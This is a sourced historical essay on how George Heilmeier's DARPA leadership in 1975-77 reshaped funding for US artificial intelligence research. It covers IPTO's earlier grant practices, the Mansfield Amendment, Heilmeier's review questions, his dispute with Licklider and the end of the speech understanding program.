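# George Heilmeier, DARPA's 1970s AI Cutbacks and the First AI Winter

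## How the Pentagon funded AI research before 1975

George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, directed DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, from around the start of 1975 to the end of 1977. The agency funded most US research in artificial intelligence (AI), which tries to make computers reason, understand language and solve problems. Heilmeier required its AI programs to show military uses, milestones and results, and some of them lost funding. Many accounts name these cuts and the Lighthill Report, a critical survey of the field that Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973, as causes of the first "AI winter". Funding for AI and interest in it are said to have fallen during this period, usually dated from 1974 to 1980.

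For about a dozen years, DARPA had supported a few AI laboratories generously and asked them for little in writing. But Congress and the agency's own managers had begun to tighten that arrangement well before Heilmeier arrived.

### A few laboratories and very little paper

The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, which became DARPA in 1972. In 1962 the agency opened the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to speed up the development of computers. Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, was an experimental psychologist who wanted computers to respond to their users immediately. He left in 1964 and returned for a second term in 1974.

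AI research was small in scale before IPTO. The Air Force and the Navy supported a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, which they got by agreeing to supervise some graduate students. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, describes how IPTO turned such projects into large laboratories. IPTO supported MIT and Carnegie first, then Stanford after McCarthy moved there in 1963, and then the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built a mobile robot called Shakey, in 1966.

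Licklider justified the spending by arguing that AI would help commanders follow events and direct their forces. The funding categories, such as problem solving, pattern recognition and natural language, were so broad that researchers could ignore immediate applications for ten years or more. MIT's Project MAC worked mainly on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. It also spent roughly $770,000 of its annual budget of about $2.3 million on AI, with few specific objectives.

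Carnegie's first grant came through an acquaintance. Allen Newell, who had written some of the earliest AI programs there with Herbert Simon, described it in Norberg's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991). Licklider had just arrived at IPTO and had some year-end money to spend within about six weeks. He knew Burt Green, the head of Carnegie's psychology department, and wrote to him that Carnegie would receive $300,000 if Green sent a letter in return. Nobody wrote a proposal. The money supported people and graduate students already doing the work they wanted to do. Later the agency agreed to pay 55 percent of the computation center's whole budget and the university 45 percent, so that nobody would have to track who had paid for each item.

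*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a later DARPA program, quotes Newell on the agency's money in the 1960s: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Newell was recalling events from three decades earlier and could not say what the first grant had paid for, but the arrangement had given him little reason to keep track.

The office could work this way because it was tiny. Roland and Shiman describe a director, a few program managers, an administrative manager and one or two secretaries, with other organizations handling the contracts. Managers usually came from the laboratories that the office supported and returned to them after a few years. They often decided on proposals within weeks, and sometimes within days, while other agencies took months or years. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computing historian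 Thomas Haigh notes that the office held no formal competitive review and did not ask laboratories to commit to specific deliverables.

Lawrence Roberts, who came to ARPA at the end of 1966 and became head of IPTO in 1969, explained the approval process in Norberg's *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (1989). He would describe a program to ARPA's director in a meeting, answer questions, and later send an "ARPA order", the document that released the money once the director signed it. Only IPTO and the director had to approve. An Army or Air Force office then checked the accounts and wrote the contract. Roberts consulted the leading researchers on most new ideas, but he could overrule them.

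IPTO's funding was concentrated partly because its contracts were large. Roberts thought able managers would not come to hand out small sums, so he gave each one a budget of $10 million or more. To limit the paperwork, he aimed for an average contract of about $1 million. Someone who needed $50,000 for an idea usually had to ask one of the armed services or get the money through the contract of a laboratory that IPTO already supported.

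### Roberts's budget line

The Defense Department's budget sorts research into numbered categories. Category 6.1 is basic research, for which the department requires no specific application. Category 6.2 is exploratory development, or applied work, which turns research towards a military use. By the early 1970s, Congress wanted more 6.2 research and proportionately less 6.1.

The boundary between the categories was loose. Roberts told Norberg that he put projects in whichever category was useful and moved them back and forth according to what was selling in Congress. A recorded rise in applied spending is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a laboratory had changed its work.

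Roberts also gave AI its own budget heading. When he arrived, IPTO funded separate projects. He began to group them into programs that a congressman could understand: a very fast computer called ILLIAC IV, a computer network, artificial intelligence, and later speech understanding. In his experience, Congress rarely paid for anything that did not already exist, so he would start work in a new area with money he already had, gather the contracts under a title, and ask for an increase the following year.

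This seems to have brought in more money, though how much more is uncertain. Roberts remembered the office's annual budget growing from about $15 million to about $50 million. Norberg's list of appropriations from congressional records ran from $18 million in 1967 to about $28 million in 1971, but Roberts thought it left out a category.

Once AI was a line in the budget, IPTO had to report on it and defend it to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress. Researchers began to feel that the agency was restricting them. The National Research Council concludes that to some extent it was, but also finds that AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. Demands for interim reports and tangible results did increase. The Council prints no yearly figures for the three laboratories in this period and relied mainly on published accounts and interviews, so its finding on funding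 is a considered judgment rather than a measurement. It is consistent with Roberts's recollection that he kept basic research at about its existing level and added applied programs.

Roberts had also begun to direct the research. He told MIT to stop working on compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into machine instructions, because he expected further work to improve them by no more than 10 percent. The university could pay for such research itself. Roberts said the researchers were upset, so the dispute over who should choose the research predated Heilmeier by some years.

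### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, as the Vietnam War added to public unease about the military's influence over university science, Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana won a restriction on defense research. Accounts differ on its content and date. Haigh, in a Communications of the ACM column, dates it to 1973 and describes it as a law aimed at ARPA. Roland and Shiman place it in the right budget year but call it a ban on basic research.

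Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which became law on 19 November 1969, barred the use of the act's funds for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The restriction applied across the Defense Department, but it allowed basic research that met this test. It covered only the money the act authorized for the fiscal year from July 1969 to June 1970.

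Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out what the department had done about it. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, sent to him in June 1970, describes a review in which the department gave its reviewers no common standard and higher officials often reversed the decisions of lower ones. Of about 6,600 basic research projects, the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434, including a Navy study of tooth decay that had run for 14 years. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million that year, about 2 percent of the department's basic research funding, although many would otherwise have been funded for years.

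ARPA disqualified no projects under the law. Its director told a House committee that the agency had already reviewed its projects in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned them towards defense, so the law mostly repeated standards it was already using. But the auditors thought ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the military services had, and they questioned several behavioral science projects, including one of nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for social scientists. Defense officials admitted to the auditors that the right wording could make nearly any project look relevant.

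The amendment added paperwork to ARPA's AI work without cancelling it. Every active project now needed a written statement of its military relevance, and from January 1970 every request for a new or extended project had to include one.

Congress softened the rule within a year. *Public Law 91-441* (1970), dated 7 October, required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left the judgment to the Secretary of Defense. It dropped the words "direct and apparent" and "specific". The act also called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share passing through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. But the new rule went further than the old one by covering defense money from "this or any other Act", so it did not expire with the budget year. Congress wrote the milder wording into permanent law in 1988, according to the U.S. Code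 (2011).

Roland and Shiman argue that the amendment's strict first version mattered long after its replacement, because the Defense Department had changed its policies to comply and kept those changes. Roberts's recollection supports a weaker version of that claim. To him the amendment meant that more 6.2 money was available and that he should present AI and speech research in military terms. When Norberg asked whether the programs actually supported military roles, Roberts answered, "More than they were before they were restated." After October 1970 the law did not require research to be immediately useful to the military, but officials who expected hostile questions from Congress had good reason to claim that it was.

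ARPA was renamed DARPA in 1972. Roland and Shiman attribute the change to Congress and read the added "Defense" as a reminder that the agency could not support a technology just because it found it interesting.

### Funding people or funding projects

Defenders of the old method can point to ARPA's early computing program, which Haigh credits with spectacular success in time-sharing, computer graphics and the work that led to the Internet. The ARPANET, which linked computers at distant research sites, grew without military demand, and the armed services took an interest once it had begun to work. Roberts thought the office's great contribution was trained people. Newell recalled that graduate students at Carnegie chose whom to work with and never had to ask whose grant would pay for them, because everyone shared the same pool of money. Roland and Shiman add that the office deliberately took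 risks, and that most of its projects failed but a few succeeded well enough to make up for the rest.

These successes support the method less directly than they seem to. By Roberts's account, the leading researchers would have voted against the ARPANET if he had asked them, because they did not want to share their computers. He told the universities that they would take part and that IPTO would buy no new machines until they had used up the capacity already on the network. The ARPANET is therefore better evidence for giving a well-informed manager money and discretion than for leaving laboratories to themselves. AI was also slower to produce useful results than time-sharing, graphics or networking, as Roland and Shiman observe, so the system's greatest successes came largely from these related fields.

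Critics objected first to the concentration of funding. A few rich centers attracted the best students and equipment, which brought them still more money, while universities that might have become excellent never got the chance. If those few centers shared a mistaken idea, the whole country's research could follow it. Computers in the 1960s were so large and expensive that they had to be concentrated somewhere, which partly answers the objection but doesn't explain why the office chose the centers by acquaintance.

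Some of ARPA's funding decisions involved personal ties that would trouble an auditor today. Licklider helped his former MIT colleague Robert Fano develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. He later returned to MIT and ran the project. Ivan Sutherland, Licklider's successor, supported a new graphics program at the University of Utah, then joined the university and helped found a company there. The historians Roland and Shiman found no significant charges of favoritism and think both men cared more about the field than about money. Researchers who depended on ARPA contracts had little reason to complain, but Roland and Shiman report much the same tolerance among researchers outside that group.

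IPTO's weak accountability is harder to excuse. Its managers visited laboratories and ended failing projects, ruthlessly by their own accounts. Roberts argued that one million-dollar site was far easier to inspect than ten small ones, but conceded that a large laboratory could hide minor projects inside its contract. This oversight depended on the manager's knowledge and candor, and it left outsiders, such as a senator or a new director, with little written evidence to judge by.

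It also left the laboratories vulnerable to cuts. AI needed costly machines and had few products to sell, so it could not easily find other funders. American funding for machine translation research had already dried up after a critical government report in 1966. An ARPA order needed only two approvals, and a director who wanted different results could change the funding terms for most American AI research by declining to sign.

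## Heilmeier's questions and the dispute with Licklider

Heilmeier had heard the Pentagon's complaints about IPTO before he had the power to act on them. He had spent about ten years at RCA Laboratories in Princeton, New Jersey, where his research on flat-panel screens led to the liquid crystal display. He left because he thought RCA was moving too slowly on the invention, and became a White House Fellow, assisting Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird. He then stayed on in the Pentagon's research and engineering office as assistant director for electronics, physical sciences and computers. In an interview, Heilmeier (2007) recalled bringing the three armed services together about once a month to cut duplicated electronics work. According to Licklider, people in other defense offices also complained to him at length about DARPA, and about IPTO in particular.

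Licklider had returned to IPTO in January 1974, after Roberts left for a company that sold network services, and he found he had much less freedom to start projects than in his first term. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of the office, quotes him as saying that Stephen Lukasik, Heilmeier's predecessor, had "a fixed idea" that a proposal without milestones was not a proposal. Stanford had to restructure a proposal that Licklider admired for its ideas.

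The pressure had already begun by May 1973, when McCarthy drafted a letter to Lukasik about a new policy that the leaders of the main AI laboratories had just heard about at a meeting. Most of them understood that DARPA would stop giving laboratories general support and would instead fund a few tasks with goals achievable in a set time. McCarthy predicted that universities would lose their basic research money and eventually the tasks as well, because they lacked the professional managers to compete for them.

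Heilmeier therefore inherited the demand for milestones, but not a plan to cut AI funding. In October 1974, Licklider told the Stanford laboratory that IPTO intended to put more money into AI, and asked for help estimating whether the field had enough competent people to use the money.

### How the review worked

Some earlier directors had stopped reading ARPA orders before signing them. Heilmeier read every one, wrote comments on it and sent it back. If the sender protested that Heilmeier didn't understand the work, Heilmeier went to that person's office to discuss it. He also questioned program managers directly, over the objections of office directors who wanted everything to go through them. Roland and Shiman report that he called this treatment a "wire brushing" and used it to make sure each order had concrete deliverables and milestones. Heilmeier said a proposal could still reach his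 desk in the morning and be funded by the afternoon.

The questions came out of these arguments. Heilmeier and his staff settled on a standard set, which they called the Catechism, and wanted the answers without jargon. The table gives the questions as he recalled them in 2007, beside the six that Roland and Shiman take from an interview published in 1990.

| Heilmeier's question (2007) | In Roland and Shiman's list | What it tends to filter out |
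|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | No | Work whose purpose only a specialist can state |
| How do people do it today, and what limits them? | Yes, as two questions | Work that repeats or barely improves on existing methods |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | Only the first half | Work that continues mainly because it has already begun |
| If it succeeds completely, what difference will it make to national security? | No | Good science with no military use |
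| What are the risks, and how will you reduce them? | No | Plans that assume nothing will go wrong |
| How long will it take, and what will it cost? | No | Open-ended support |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Yes, as three questions | Work whose failure nobody could detect |

Both lists are recollections from long after the event, and they differ most on the military question. Half of the earlier list concerns measuring progress, and none of it mentions defense. Documents from 1975 show that Heilmeier constantly asked about defense, so the later list is probably more accurate on that point. According to Heilmeier, some DARPA office directors still had the questions printed on the backs of their business cards in 2007.

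The exams were awkward for basic research. Les Earnest, who helped run the Stanford laboratory, told Telepolis that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." That is a good objection to promising a particular result by a particular date, but a weaker one to an exam, because researchers can test whether a method has begun to work without predicting what they will find. But an exam requires an agreed test, and a radar engineer measuring the echo from an aircraft had a much clearer one than a researcher trying to make a program reason.

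### Stanford's formal reasoning proposal

McCarthy's 1975 proposal shows how the questions worked in practice. Part of it concerned formal reasoning, in which researchers express knowledge in logic and study how a computer can prove conclusions from it. In February, after detailed comments from Licklider, McCarthy promised a new version with an introduction that even most non-scientists could follow and the technical material in appendices. His group leaders welcomed the comments, and one said they had "restored his faith in the government".

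Licklider had also asked whether McCarthy could remove every mention of chess. McCarthy replied that chess was to AI what the fruit fly was to genetics, a comparison he credited to the Russian researcher A. S. Kronrod. Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, McCarthy wrote, but nobody can keep a thousand of them in a bottle. Stanford was using a chess problem to study human reasoning and did not plan to build a chess player, a distinction McCarthy illustrated with an analogy to military intelligence.

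On 25 August IPTO sent McCarthy a partial and mostly negative reaction. It raised no doubt about the quality of the science, but the total was considerably more than the office had budgeted, and the section on language was still too indefinite. The redirected work on computer vision looked "very helpful". IPTO wrote that headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems".

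McCarthy answered Licklider that formal reasoning was one of AI's fundamental problems and that only Stanford was pursuing it. He said that if he could not keep up a viable effort, he would give up DARPA's support rather than the subject, and confine himself to paper studies. He complained that he was turning into an administrator of separate projects, with no say over which research looked most promising. To settle the matter, he proposed that outside consultants judge whether the subject was scientifically important, and that a group such as the Jasons, university scientists who advised the Pentagon, judge whether applied AI needed a core of basic research.

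Formal reasoning stayed in the program, though McCarthy lost some freedom to decide how much support it deserved. In early October Earnest told Stanford's group leaders that DARPA funding would probably continue at about the same level for the next 18 months. Later that month IPTO asked the laboratories to outline their basic AI work under three headings, one of which was formal reasoning, with places for Stanford and MIT. Each laboratory had to supply milestones up to 1980, although IPTO accepted that the later ones would be more general.

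### The Easter message

On 2 April, Licklider (1975) had sent a long warning to the leading AI researchers, among them McCarthy, Newell, Patrick Winston at MIT and Nils Nilsson at SRI. He wrote that DARPA's front office increasingly undervalued basic research and preferred work on immediate military problems that already had a "buyer" in the services. He too wanted DARPA to solve military problems, but he expected the solutions to come from new methods.

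The money already spent made his case harder. He estimated that DARPA had put more than $50 million into basic AI research over more than ten years, and any director would naturally ask what national defense had gained. (A planning outline from the same spring put the investment at more than $35 million.) Most people who heard the question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO itself cited programming techniques, a large part of time-sharing, and three programs that performed at about the level of human experts: Dendral, which interpreted chemical measurements; Mycin, which advised on medical treatment; and Macsyma, which did algebra and calculus. Licklider thought this answer didn't address defense administrators' real question, which was where the intelligent weapons were.

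Licklider (1988) recalled in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* that he had not felt much pressure to make a military case for his work in his first term. Now he faced a director who did not share his assumptions. Licklider assumed that computers able to understand language and speech would matter profoundly to the military. Heilmeier, he wrote, wanted to know who in the department needed such computers and would pay for them now. This is a harsher test than the one Heilmeier remembered in 2007, in which he invited researchers to imagine success beyond their wildest dreams. Long-term AI research could fairly easily pass the test Heilmeier remembered and still fail the one Licklider described.

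Licklider was describing an opponent's views, but he was writing at the time and to people who would soon meet Heilmeier themselves. Heilmeier did not apply the buyer test evenly. He was proudest of an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and he recalled that the Air Force was "dead set against" DARPA building it until he persuaded its chief of staff to order cooperation. A project with a reluctant customer could survive if the director believed in it, but Heilmeier did not yet believe in AI.

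The message set out what each man wanted from IPTO. Licklider gave one item from each of the office's seven programs, except speech, from which he gave two.

| Subject | Heilmeier's list | Licklider's list |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Detect key words; build systems that understand speech, if the military has a clear use for them | Let people talk to computers in natural, continuous speech; compress speech for secure transmission |
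| Software | Solve the department's "Software Problem" | Remove excessive cost, delay and error |
| Command and control | Make a real contribution | Build a secure, integrated system like the ARPANET, with satellite and radio links |
| Signals | Read Morse code through noise; help another DARPA office with sonar | |
| Maintenance | | Guide poorly trained technicians through complex repairs |
| Images | | Interpret photographs automatically |
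| Data and climate | | Manage very large databases; model how major human projects affect the climate |

The two lists were more alike than Licklider's pessimism suggests. They shared three subjects, and vehicle maintenance was already one of the "silver bullets", Heilmeier's name for the few large advances he wanted DARPA to concentrate on. They differed mainly in scope. Heilmeier wanted a computer that could pick a few words out of a stream of speech, while Licklider wanted one that could hold a conversation. Thirteen years later, Licklider was more hopeful than he had been in 1975. He used speech and Morse code to explain how military and academic aims diverge. He said that an intelligence officer wants to catch a few critical words and a scientist wants continuous speech, but that a single project can satisfy both if it includes both sides.

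By Tuesday he had more definite news. He and his deputy, David Russell, had spent an hour and a half on Monday with Heilmeier and another senior DARPA official, Alexander Tachmindji. DARPA would no longer fund AI in an "open-ended" way. It wanted to redirect most of the research to testing whether AI could already meet real defense needs. IPTO was to ask other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to take over basic AI research or at least pay more of its cost. Some contracts would get extensions of perhaps six months while the work changed direction.

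The total AI budget was to stay level for the time being, but it now had to pay for applications as well, so basic research would shrink unless another agency contributed funding. Heilmeier had not yet decided how to divide the money between the two, and Licklider expected him to do so if IPTO moved too slowly.

Licklider conceded that IPTO "is (and always has been) weak" in its connections with the Defense Department, and wrote that its staff had been trying to fix this before Heilmeier arrived. He also thought that basic research could not thrive while "playing so much to itself", and he suspected that critics were right to say it did so.

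On Wednesday he proposed a compromise in which IPTO would build up an engineering and applications wing, bringing in companies and military laboratories to work with the universities. IPTO would spend a much larger share of its money on putting discoveries into use. Its budget would stay level or fall at first, but each success would help it argue for more of both kinds of research. University groups would gain users, and their ideas would reach ordinary military software in three years instead of thirty. He was accepting most of what Heilmeier wanted in the short run, but asking in return for later growth, which Heilmeier had not promised.

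The laboratories immediately began preparing their case. By 12 April Earnest had drafted "A Look up the Road to AI", which tried to link current research to problems of direct interest to the department. The spring planning outline also listed as a problem that DARPA alone provided perhaps 75 percent of the field's support. That dependence made Heilmeier's advice to find other sponsors sound, whatever his motive.

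### Conflicting memories

Heilmeier later said the quarrel was about accountability. AI researchers told him that their job was basic research and his was to get the money to them. He replied that they wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress and expected "money without proposals". In his telling, both sides then compromised, with the researchers taking on some near-term problems and DARPA continuing to fund basic research.

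The complaint fits the 1960s, when Carnegie could receive its first grant in exchange for a letter. It fits Stanford in 1975 poorly, because McCarthy's laboratory had written a proposal, revised it on request and answered questions about it for months. McCarthy resisted headquarters deciding which scientific problems were worth funding, and more paperwork would not have resolved that disagreement.

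Licklider came to think he had misjudged Heilmeier. In a recollection that Telepolis quotes, he said Heilmeier had seemed "initially dead against AI" but "certainly was educatable", and later promoted the field at Texas Instruments. Licklider wished he had been more patient. Heilmeier wanted to understand AI as he understood liquid crystals, and a physicist's style of presentation might have worked better. But Licklider had written in his Easter message that Heilmeier was bright, gave IPTO plenty of time and took an active part in discussions, and still the two sides made little progress. This suggests that more briefings might not have helped much.

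Marvin Denicoff, who supported computer science at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Heilmeier asked the Jasons to examine AI and at first wanted to eliminate the field, then settled for ending the speech program. The instructions of spring 1975 do not fit a plan to eliminate AI, since they kept its total budget level and included a promise to limit the damage during the change. Denicoff may have known of intentions that Licklider did not, but the message was written closer to the events.

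Newell entered the dispute within weeks. His seven-page *E-mail from Allen Newell to J. C. R. Licklider* (1975) is dated 16 April, and the Feigenbaum Papers Collection's *Additions to Collection* lists a memo he wrote that year as "re Heilmeier". In an interview quoted by Telepolis, he summed up Heilmeier's attitude, after $35 million of support, as "Now it's time to deliver". Newell distinguished such officials from others at the agency who talked about applications mainly to win money for long-term research. Licklider's compromise took the second approach, much as Roberts had when he restated AI programs in military terms for Congress.

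### Licklider leaves

Licklider left DARPA more or less when he had planned to, although Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier drove him out and made it almost impossible to find a successor. They date the departure to August 1975, seven months after Heilmeier arrived. Licklider had told the readers of the Easter message that he was thinking of returning to MIT in September, and that most of them already knew. In late August McCarthy apologized for making matters more tense just before that move.

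Heilmeier may still have influenced Licklider's decision to leave. Licklider thought he could no longer stay halfway between fighting the new policy and containing it, and would have to "leave and fight or stay and join". He also feared that leaving suddenly would hurt the program. The dispute probably made a longer stay less attractive, but saying it drove him out would overstate its role, since he had announced his departure months ahead.

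Licklider worried more about who would succeed him. He warned in the message that unless he could find a strong candidate first, Heilmeier might give the job to someone "strongly applications-oriented". Heads of IPTO had usually chosen their own successors, but according to Telepolis, Heilmeier made the choice this time. He promoted Russell, an Army colonel with a doctorate in physics.

Roland and Shiman report that AI researchers resisted Russell's appointment because he had neither the background nor the experience of earlier heads, but the researchers could not block it and eventually learned to work with him. Russell saw no contradiction in tying IPTO's programs to military missions. He also knew what his director would read, and that October he asked Stanford for a jargon-free summary of its recent achievements, written at the level of *Scientific American* and explaining why each one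 mattered.

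## What happened to AI budgets and projects under Heilmeier

Russell took charge of IPTO after its budget had stopped growing. Roland and Shiman report that the office's total budget stayed flat during Heilmeier's tenure, while applied work overtook basic research. In the early 1970s, the office had spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied work. In the fiscal 1980 budget, the shares were 42 percent for basic research and 58 percent for applied work.

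### How a level budget cut basic research

The move towards applied work began before Heilmeier, but at first it took little money from basic research. IPTO spent all its money on basic research in the 1960s, and most of the applied funding in the early 1970s was added to that. Once the total budget stopped growing, every extra dollar for applications had to come out of basic research.

If IPTO had a constant budget of $100, its spending on basic research would fall from $60 to $42, a 30 percent cut. Spending on applied work would rise from $40 to $58, a 45 percent increase.

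Prices were also rising quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index averaged 53.8 in 1975 and 60.6 in 1977, so $100 in 1977 bought about as much as $89 had in 1975. The last column of the table adjusts the new mix for this inflation.

| | Early 1970s mix | Fiscal 1980 mix, same total | Fiscal 1980 mix after two years' inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 60 | 42 | 37.3 |
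| Applied work | 40 | 58 | 51.5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 88.8 |

On these assumptions, basic research lost about 38 percent of its purchasing power. The figure is rough because laboratories spent their money on salaries and computers, whose costs did not move with consumer prices.

The change also can't all be attributed to Heilmeier, since fiscal 1980 began in October 1979, almost two years after he left. Roland and Shiman place the reversal during his tenure but give no yearly figures to show how far it had gone by 1977. Some of the change may have been relabeling, because Roberts had moved projects between the two categories to suit Congress and his successors could do the same.

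DARPA's overall funding had already been falling in constant dollars for about five years when Heilmeier arrived. Robert Fossum, who succeeded him as director, told a Senate committee in 1981 that the decline was steady from 1970 to 1976. Heilmeier recalled in *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007) that he had to fight for every dollar because some members of Congress wanted to move research money into weapons systems that needed it sooner.

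None of these figures covers AI alone. IPTO also paid for networks and computer design, and the National Research Council's separate figures for AI begin in 1984. The best evidence from the time is an instruction from spring 1975 to keep total AI funding level while also using it to pay for applications. If AI then followed the pattern of the whole office, funding for its basic research fell about 30 percent in dollars by the end of the decade.

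Robert Kahn, who managed IPTO's networking projects, had no trouble justifying them to Heilmeier. The two had been graduate students together at Princeton, and the networks were already useful to the armed services. AI had neither advantage, so it may have borne more than its share of the loss.

Other agencies could not easily make up the difference. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Dendral project at Stanford, said in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989) that a typical National Science Foundation grant around 1970 was $25,000 to $35,000, and that the most an applicant could expect was perhaps $75,000. That would pay for one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary, but not for a large experimental system. IPTO's plan to have the foundation take over basic AI research therefore had little chance of working unless the foundation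 made larger grants.

### The speech program

The clearest loss was speech research. Roberts had started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had publicly ridiculed the idea that anyone could soon build a flexible machine that recognized continuous speech. Researchers at Bell had built systems in the 1950s that recognized single spoken digits. Continuous speech is harder because people normally run their words together, so a computer has to work out where each one begins.

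Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended starting with 1,000 words on one narrow subject, with only a few speakers and no background noise. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five. IPTO's whole budget at the time was $28 million according to the congressional record, or $50 million as Roberts remembered it, so speech took between 6 and 11 percent of it.

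The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts. Five years later, the contractors had three systems to demonstrate.

HARPY, from Carnegie Mellon, combined its information about sounds, words and grammar into a single network of permitted sentences. It then searched the network for the path that best matched the sound, dropping unpromising paths along the way. Carnegie's other system, HEARSAY-II, kept the different kinds of knowledge in separate modules. These added hypotheses about syllables, words and phrases to a shared database, the "blackboard", where other modules could build on them or reject them. (The National Research Council names HEARSAY-I as the system Carnegie demonstrated, but that was an earlier program, which got 69 percent of sentences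 wrong over a range of tasks.) BBN's system was HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). SRI and SDC were developing a fourth system together, but nobody tested it.

Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reviewed the results in 1977. HARPY understood about 95 percent of its test sentences, HEARSAY-II about 90 percent and HWIM 44 percent. The program's plan had allowed errors in up to 10 percent of sentences, so HARPY, with a vocabulary of just over 1,000 words, met the target.

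But the systems were not given the same test. At any point in a sentence, an average of about 33 words could come next in HARPY's restricted language, compared with nearly 200 in HWIM's, so HWIM had many more chances to make a mistake. The National Research Council reports that DARPA and its contractors had not settled the details of testing when the program began, and the results set off a dispute. Some researchers and some DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed.

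DARPA let the program end in 1976 and refused to fund the second five years. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut speech funding drastically because the research had missed its benchmarks. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, given HARPY's score. In Licklider's account, which the National Research Council quotes, the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had produced no conspicuously good device. Both accounts can be true if Heilmeier judged the program by its use to the military. A system that understood only sentences from a narrow, prearranged grammar could meet the written target and still be of little help to an officer who needed to talk to a computer.

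Heilmeier demanded midterm and final exams for research, and speech research came closer than most of AI to having one. It had a numerical target and a deadline, and its best system reached the target. The research still lost its funding, partly because the test had not been agreed on in advance. When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods first.

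DARPA refused to renew its five-year speech program but did not cancel it halfway. The program began in 1971 and ran to 1976, and Carnegie Mellon's group was still working under it that year. Popular accounts often say instead that DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. The online article *AI winter* dates the agency's frustration with Carnegie's speech work to 1971–75 and its wider AI cutbacks to 1973–74. The earlier dates do not fit the program's history. Heilmeier took office only around the start of 1975, and in April 1975, speech research was on both his list of aims for IPTO and Licklider's. The $3 million was also the annual budget for the whole program, which at least five organizations shared.

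Refusing the renewal still did real damage. Newell told Norberg that Heilmeier had tried to cut back AI, especially speech recognition. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research thought the work was too valuable to lose, and he later persuaded Kahn to fund a study of each site's achievements and failures.

Some of the ideas survived in industry. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie, had built DRAGON, a forerunner of HARPY that relied on the probability of one sound or word following another. They took the approach to IBM in 1975, where their program recognized a 1,000-word vocabulary but needed about an hour to decode a sentence. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, and in 1997 the company began selling continuous dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Critics of the 1976 decision can cite this as evidence that the research was worth continuing, but it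 equally supports Licklider's view that speech understanding was ahead of its time, since the product arrived two decades later and ran on far faster computers.

### What Heilmeier paid for instead

Heilmeier gave AI researchers two military problems. One involved Morse code, which armed forces still used widely. He wanted a computer to read the message and identify the operator from their distinctive touch on the key, known as a "fist". Several university scientists took up the problem.

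The other was sonar. The Navy's underwater microphones produced wavy lines on smoky paper, and a few experienced people could pick out a submarine from the lines. Heilmeier asked whether a computer could do the same. He recalled both efforts as "reasonably successful" but gave no measure of success.

He did not name the sonar program, but he was probably thinking of HASP, which Feigenbaum and colleagues built using a blackboard like HEARSAY-II's. Interpreting sonar has the same structure as understanding speech. A speech system turns a noisy signal into sounds, words and a sentence, while HASP turned one into engine noises, ships and a picture of what was happening at sea. HASP therefore supports Heilmeier's belief that AI could already help the military. It also supports Licklider's belief that military solutions would come from general methods, because the blackboard came out of the speech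 program that DARPA declined to renew. Work on HASP had begun around 1973, so Heilmeier encouraged this kind of application but did not originate it.

The largest military project was the Advanced Command and Control Applications Testbed, a simulated Navy command center. According to Roland and Shiman, it was networked to other command centers and could model war games for the Pacific Fleet. It served one of Heilmeier's "silver bullets", a command system that would adapt to the commander rather than the reverse. The testbed also gave IPTO a way to try out its research with naval officers, much as Licklider had proposed when he asked for an applications wing.

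Heilmeier also promoted Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language McCarthy had invented in the late 1950s. Lisp stores logical formulas, sentences and even other programs as lists, so it suits programs that reason about symbols. Ordinary computers of the time ran Lisp slowly. A Lisp machine was as useful to a researcher studying mathematical proof as to one building a Navy system, so this part of Heilmeier's program helped the people who complained about him.

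AI researchers thus gained equipment, users and some worthwhile problems. Roland and Shiman conclude that, by all accounts, Heilmeier's measures brought some good reforms, though the researchers found them hard to accept. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) presents him as a mediator who worked with AI's leaders to keep the field focused on research and useful to the Pentagon. Heilmeier said that these projects let him tell Congress that the research was producing something useful. This gave AI some protection when Congress was looking for research money to move elsewhere, but the role of protector doesn't fit well with his early hostility to AI or with the end of the speech program.

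### "Cut to almost nothing"

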